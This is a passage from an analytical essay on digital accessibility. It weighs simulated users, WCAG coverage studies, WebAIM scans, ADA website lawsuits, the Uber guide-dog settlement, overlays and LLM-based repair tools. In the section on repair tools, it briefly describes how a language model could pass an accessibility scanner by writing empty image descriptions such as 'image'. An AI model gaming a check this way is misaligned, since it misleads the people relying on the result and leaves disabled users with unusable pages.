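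Simulated users are also too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same customer-service-style tasks and reported in 2026 that the simulators were too cooperative and uniform, and showed little realistic frustration.

As a result, AI agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated users with participants of different ages and dialects in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies. Neither study was about disability, but the problem could well be worse for disabled users, because a simulated user doesn't get tired from typing with a head switch.

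Simulations can also repeat stereotypes. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites research in which AI-written profiles of people with complex needs seemed informative but often relied on stereotypes and lacked the nuance of profiles written by humans.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), a model's ranking of the most important objects in 120 images agreed fairly well with rankings by people with low vision (a kappa of 0.70). But only four people took part, all men, and each image was ranked by just one of them, so the study couldn't show how much people with low vision agree with each other. In the *VIP-Sim* (2025) study, people with visual impairments compared their own sight with a simulation that alters what a sighted designer sees. Five of them, a majority, thought it reproduced their impairment well. Almost no earlier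 simulator had been checked this way.

*NeuroDivSim* (2026) uses simulation to examine how interfaces suit different ways of thinking, and doesn't treat it as a substitute for neurodivergent participants. That seems the right use for now. If a simulated user gets stuck, a developer can look at the screen, find the cause and ask a disabled tester whether the problem is real. The developer learns much less when the simulated user succeeds, because a real person might still fail.

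## Do standards and lawsuits produce access?

Accessibility standards and individual lawsuits avoid much of the trouble with small samples, but they are worth having only if they make products easier to use. The web is the best place to check this, because it has had published accessibility guidelines since 1999 and has drawn thousands of American lawsuits.

### What blind users ran into

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) compared the problems that blind people had on real websites with those that web guidelines cover. Thirty-two blind screen reader users tried typical tasks, such as booking concert tickets, on 16 websites. Ten people tested each site, thinking aloud as they worked, and the group ran into 1,383 problems in total.

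For each problem, the researchers then looked for a success criterion in WCAG 2.0, the current version at the time, that clearly addressed it. If they found one, they checked whether the page met it.

| | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| No criterion covered the problem | 49.6% |
| A criterion covered it, but the page didn't meet the criterion | 42.0% |
| The page met the criterion, but the user had the problem anyway | 8.4% |

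Perfect conformity would therefore have removed at most 42% of the problems, and perhaps fewer, because meeting a criterion doesn't always help. In 41 cases, people couldn't tell where a link led even though the page met the criterion on describing links.

The biggest gap in the guidelines concerned finding information. In 187 cases, it was missing from the page where people expected it or appeared on a page where they didn't. Other problems the guidelines didn't cover included slow pages and broken links. Power and colleagues argue that an accessibility standard should deal with these problems even though they annoy sighted people too, because earlier research found that blind people rate such shared problems as more severe. One of their examples is an insurance page that explains at length why insurance matters before it lists any plans. A sighted reader can skim past the introduction much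 faster than a screen reader user can.

Power and colleagues also report that sites conforming to the guidelines didn't have significantly fewer problems than the others, but with only 16 sites, this is weak evidence that conformity makes no difference. Only four sites conformed at any level, and the researchers counted three near misses with them. Those seven sites had an average of 59 problems each, compared with 108 for the other nine. When the researchers left out one extreme site, they also found that people had more problems on sites that failed more criteria (a correlation of 0.54).

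Power and colleagues cite two earlier studies of the first version of the guidelines, with similar results. In a British investigation of 100 websites, the guidelines covered 55% of disabled users' problems, and in a much smaller study they covered 27%. There seems to be no newer replication with WCAG 2.1, which American and European rules now use. The 50% figure also applies only to blind people, and the guidelines may cover more or less of the problems of people with aphasia or dyslexia.

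Even deciding whether a page conforms is difficult. In another experiment that Power and colleagues describe, 22 experts and 27 non-experts checked pages against WCAG 2.0. For half of the criteria, fewer than 80% of the evaluators agreed on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the real problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were not real.

### What a scan can find

Many companies rely on scanning software, which is much cheaper than experts. The HTTP Archive cites a comparison by the British government's web team in which every popular tool found less than half of the accessibility errors.

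The share of accessibility errors a tool finds depends on whether you count individual errors or kinds of error. WebAIM (2025), an American accessibility organisation, found an average of 51 detectable errors on popular home pages, 29.6 of which were text with too little contrast. A tool that measures contrast well could therefore find most of the individual errors on a page while missing most kinds of error.

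If software finds under half of the faults, and the guidelines cover about half of blind people's problems, then a clean scan rules out perhaps a quarter of those problems. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests, but it suggests that a company learns little from a scan alone.

### A million home pages

WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports the share of those pages with at least one detectable failure to meet the guidelines.

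| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

That is an improvement of less than two percentage points in seven years. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the last year, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

These figures include only errors that software can detect, so the share of pages that fully conform must be lower still. But one fault is enough to fail a page, and in 2025 almost a quarter of the pages had five or fewer faults. WebAIM also found that the better pages had been improving while the worst got worse, which the average doesn't show. Pages had 61% more elements in 2025 than six years earlier, so developers may be fixing old faults while adding new ones.

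Technical difficulty doesn't explain the lack of progress. Six kinds of error, including low contrast, images without descriptions and unlabeled form fields, make up 96% of the total, and developers have known how to fix all of them for decades. Power and colleagues attributed 42% of problems to unmet criteria, which also suggests that getting developers to follow the existing guidelines would help more than refining the wording.

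Developers may make their pages more accessible when they are required to. Pages on the .gov domain, which American governments use, averaged 19.6 accessibility errors in 2025, while pages on shopping sites averaged 71.2. American governments have clearer legal duties to provide access than online shops do. But government pages also carry fewer advertisements, and WebAIM found more errors on pages with advertising, so the law may explain only part of the difference.

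### Who sues, and how often

Title III of the ADA has no web rule for private businesses, so much of the pressure on them comes from lawsuits. The usual count of these suits, 3,117 in federal courts in 2025, comes from Launey and Vu (2026) of Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* and a press release from EcomBack (2026) give rival counts, and both companies sell accessibility services.

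| Counted by | What they counted | Suits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Launey and Vu | Websites, federal courts | 3,117 |
| UsableNet | Websites, apps and video, federal courts, to 15 December | 3,195 |
| UsableNet | The same, in New York and California state courts | 1,919 |
| EcomBack | Websites, federal and state courts | 3,948 |

Even the trend in lawsuits is uncertain. Launey and Vu report that federal suits rose 27% from 2024, to just below the 2022 record of 3,255, while UsableNet reports a slight fall. LoPresti (*Who gets sued*, 2026) warns against adding federal and state counts together, because no publisher explains how it treats a case that appears in both kinds of court.

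No full-year count is available for 2026 yet. LoPresti quotes EcomBack's figure of 1,037 federal and state suits in the first quarter, about 5% more than a year earlier. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 federal suits in the first half of the year, but their count covers every kind of title III case, including those about steps and parking spaces. If 36% of these suits were about websites, as in 2025, there would be about 1,800 website suits.

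A few plaintiffs and law firms bring most of the suits. EcomBack found that 251 plaintiffs, represented by 40 law firms, filed all 3,948 suits in 2025, and that 33 of those plaintiffs filed more than half, about 60 each. In the first quarter of 2026, ten firms filed 83%. The defence firm Barclay Damon reports in *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) that the New York firm Mizrahi Kroub has filed more than 3,000 such suits in federal court over the years.

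### The complaint and the defence

Critics argue that these suits make money for lawyers and do little for disabled people. Some disability advocates partly agree. On her website, LFLegal, the disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold distinguishes civil rights cases from "quick-hit" suits that mainly enrich a lawyer. She fears that these quick-hit suits will turn politicians and judges against the ADA.

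The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar complaint about a proposed class settlement with the clothing retailer Fashion Nova. It urged the court to reject the deal because it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers generously without guaranteeing that blind customers could use the retailer's site. The settlement website the lawyers set up was also inaccessible to people with vision disabilities.

The defence of repeat plaintiffs starts with the shortage of other enforcement. Because private plaintiffs under title III usually can't win damages, few people would go through a lawsuit over one shop. Somebody who is willing to sue repeatedly may be the only person enforcing the law. And since 96% of popular home pages have detectable faults, a blind person could find something to complain about on nearly every site they visit. Sixty suits from one plaintiff may mean only that sixty shops broke the law.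 (Some state laws do allow damages, though, which gives plaintiffs another reason to sue and is partly why many Californian suits are now in state courts.)

Courts differ on how much a plaintiff's motive matters. *August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update* (Nakata, 2026) describes a blind man who sued a leather goods shop in New York over its website. The judge threw out the case because the man was "merely a 'tester'" and the shop had never sold the Brazilian leather he said he wanted. The same month, a blind tester in Florida won a default judgment against a clothing shop. Nakata reasonably asks how disabled people are supposed to find out what a shop sells without searching its website. Whether settlements require anyone to fix the site would be a better test of abuse than the number of suits.

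### Whether suits improve websites

Researchers have hardly studied whether legal action makes websites more accessible. The closest evidence comes from case studies that compared archived websites of five organisations that had faced legal action with those of similar organisations that hadn't. The results suggest that legal action worked against Atlanta's transit agency, Southwest Airlines and Priceline, but the evidence is weaker for AOL and the jewellery chain Claire's. Because these were a few prominent cases, we can infer little from them about thousands of quick suits against small shops.

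Groves, a practitioner, criticises mass legal threats in *Drive-by demand letters and lawsuit threats do not help advance accessibility*, but concedes that they make websites more accessible almost immediately. He may be right, but this is his impression and he gives no measurements to support it.

However, UsableNet found that 1,427 of the federal suits in 2025, or 45%, were against companies that had already been sued. Some may have paid a settlement and changed nothing. Others may have fixed the site and broken it again in a redesign, or fixed one fault and been sued over another. The first suit didn't produce lasting access in any of these cases, but we don't know how many companies fixed their sites and were never sued again.

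Lawsuits may also lead companies to fix the wrong faults. UsableNet reports a defence lawyer's advice that a company facing its first claim should start with the barriers that scanning software can detect. This makes sense for the company, presumably because plaintiffs' lawyers can run the same software. But an unusable checkout may matter far more to a blind customer than pale grey text in the footer.

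WebAIM's trend can't settle the question. If each federal suit in 2025 had fixed every failure on a different one of the million home pages, the share of pages with failures would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Uber and guide dogs

Even a well-funded lawsuit followed by years of supervision can change less than the plaintiffs hoped. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber in 2014, alleging that drivers routinely refused blind people with service dogs, charged them cancellation fees and left some stranded in extreme weather. The court declined to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled in April 2016.

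The settlement required Uber to make complaints easier to report and to remind drivers, through a notice in the app, of their duty to accept service dogs. According to *Final Uber Settlement Approval* by Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, one of the firms that represented the riders, Uber would remove any driver who knowingly refused a service dog even once, or who drew more than one complaint of refusing one, whatever the intent. The Federation would also send testers to check compliance. The court later awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $2.8 million in fees and costs, including those for monitoring, according to Berry, Liu and Marsh in *National Federation of the Blind of California v. Uber Technologies*.

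The agreement was to last three and a half years, with an independent monitor reviewing Uber's data. In 2020 the Federation asked the court to extend it because refusals were still common. The judge declined (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Extend the Court's Jurisdiction and Modify Settlement*, 2020). The settlement allowed an extension if the monitor found that Uber had not substantially complied, but the monitor hadn't recommended one. The Federation didn't allege that Uber had broken the terms, only that discrimination remained pervasive. The judge added that the Federation's own data suggested Uber had reduced discrimination, "albeit only slightly".

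The public can't see the precise complaint figures because the judge sealed them at Uber's request. The judge held only that the Federation hadn't shown that Uber fell short of substantial compliance, though the Congressional Research Service reads the order as a finding that Uber did comply. Under either reading, a company could do what the settlement required while drivers kept refusing blind riders. The Justice Department made many of the same allegations when it sued Uber in 2025.

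The Uber settlement shows a weakness of process standards such as Canada's. Uber's duties were mostly procedures, and the settlement set no maximum refusal rate above which the court would step in. If it had, the Federation could have argued about whether Uber exceeded that rate instead of whether it followed the procedures. The testers' results would be a better measure than complaints alone, because easier reporting can raise complaints even as refusals fall.

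### Software that promises to fix a website

Some companies sell "accessibility widgets", or overlays, which add a menu to a website and try to repair its faults automatically. The best-known company, accessiBe, advertised that its AI-powered widget could make any website conform to the guidelines. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million over misleading claims. UsableNet's *ADA Website Compliance Lawsuit Tracker* also lists the case.

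EcomBack found accessibility widgets on nearly 25% of the websites that plaintiffs sued over in 2025. So a widget doesn't prevent a lawsuit, but we can't tell from this figure whether it makes one more or less likely, because EcomBack doesn't report how many similar websites use widgets and weren't sued. EcomBack and UsableNet also sell competing services.

Language models can do more than those widgets because they can rewrite a page's code. *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (2026) tested a repair tool on 12 public websites. The tool fixed every detected Level A and AA error on eight of them. It fixed only 24% on a Spanish regional health service's site, where the old and unusual code gave little indication of what each part was for. On the other three, it fixed between 45% and 47%, and a person would have had to restructure the code to fix the rest. These results are better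 than the Justice Department's doubts about AI repair would suggest, but the tool fixed a smaller share of errors on the sites that most needed repair.

"Every detected error" is also a weaker result than it sounds. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) likewise uses a scanner, axe-core, to measure faults before and after a repair. A model can pass a scan without helping anybody, for instance by describing a photograph as "image", which removes the error for a missing description. People already do this. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, 13.4% of images with descriptions had questionable ones, such as "graphic", "blank" or a file name.

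These tests measure repair, and a model that can fix a page when told to may still write an inaccessible one when nobody mentions accessibility. Models learn from the existing web, where nearly every popular home page has accessibility faults. AI-written code might have contributed to the rise in errors in 2026, but a scan of a finished page can't show who wrote it. A developer who uses a model to write a site should therefore ask for accessible code, scan the result and then have disabled people try it.

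### What carries over to AI

Lessons from the web apply most directly to the fixed parts of an AI product, such as a chatbot's text box and buttons. A standard can catch faults there, but developers will probably ignore many of its requirements unless a buyer, regulator or court insists. The gap that Power and colleagues found is likely to be wider for chatbots, because many of the possible faults are in the answers, which Level AA hardly covers. For example, an answer with three paragraphs of preamble has the same fault as their insurance page.

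Lawsuits over the answers would be harder to bring, because a judge or an expert witness can miss an intermittent fault as easily as an auditor can. A plaintiff could get around this by asking the same question 100 times, which costs very little and would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears in one answer in ten, unless the company had already changed the model.

The more serious difficulty is that chatbots can change faster than legal cases proceed. The Uber case took almost six years from the first complaint to the end of monitoring, and a developer may replace a chatbot's model several times in one year. An order to repair a particular version would be out of date before anybody could enforce it. Websites change too, which may be why some companies were sued twice, but a web developer can usually see which template a redesign affects, whereas a new model can change every answer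 at once.

A useful order or standard would therefore have to apply to each new version, for example by requiring the developer to rerun a fixed set of tests and publish the results. A court might reject such a requirement as the sort of "performance standard" the judge refused in the first Lyft trial, so it would be easier to write into a regulation or a purchasing contract.

AI should be easier to improve than the web in one respect. Fixing a million home pages takes something like a million separate repairs, by companies that mostly have no accessibility staff. Many chatbots, however, run on models from a handful of developers. If one developer trained its model to describe images properly or keep answers short on request, thousands of products could improve with the next update, although an update could also make them all worse.
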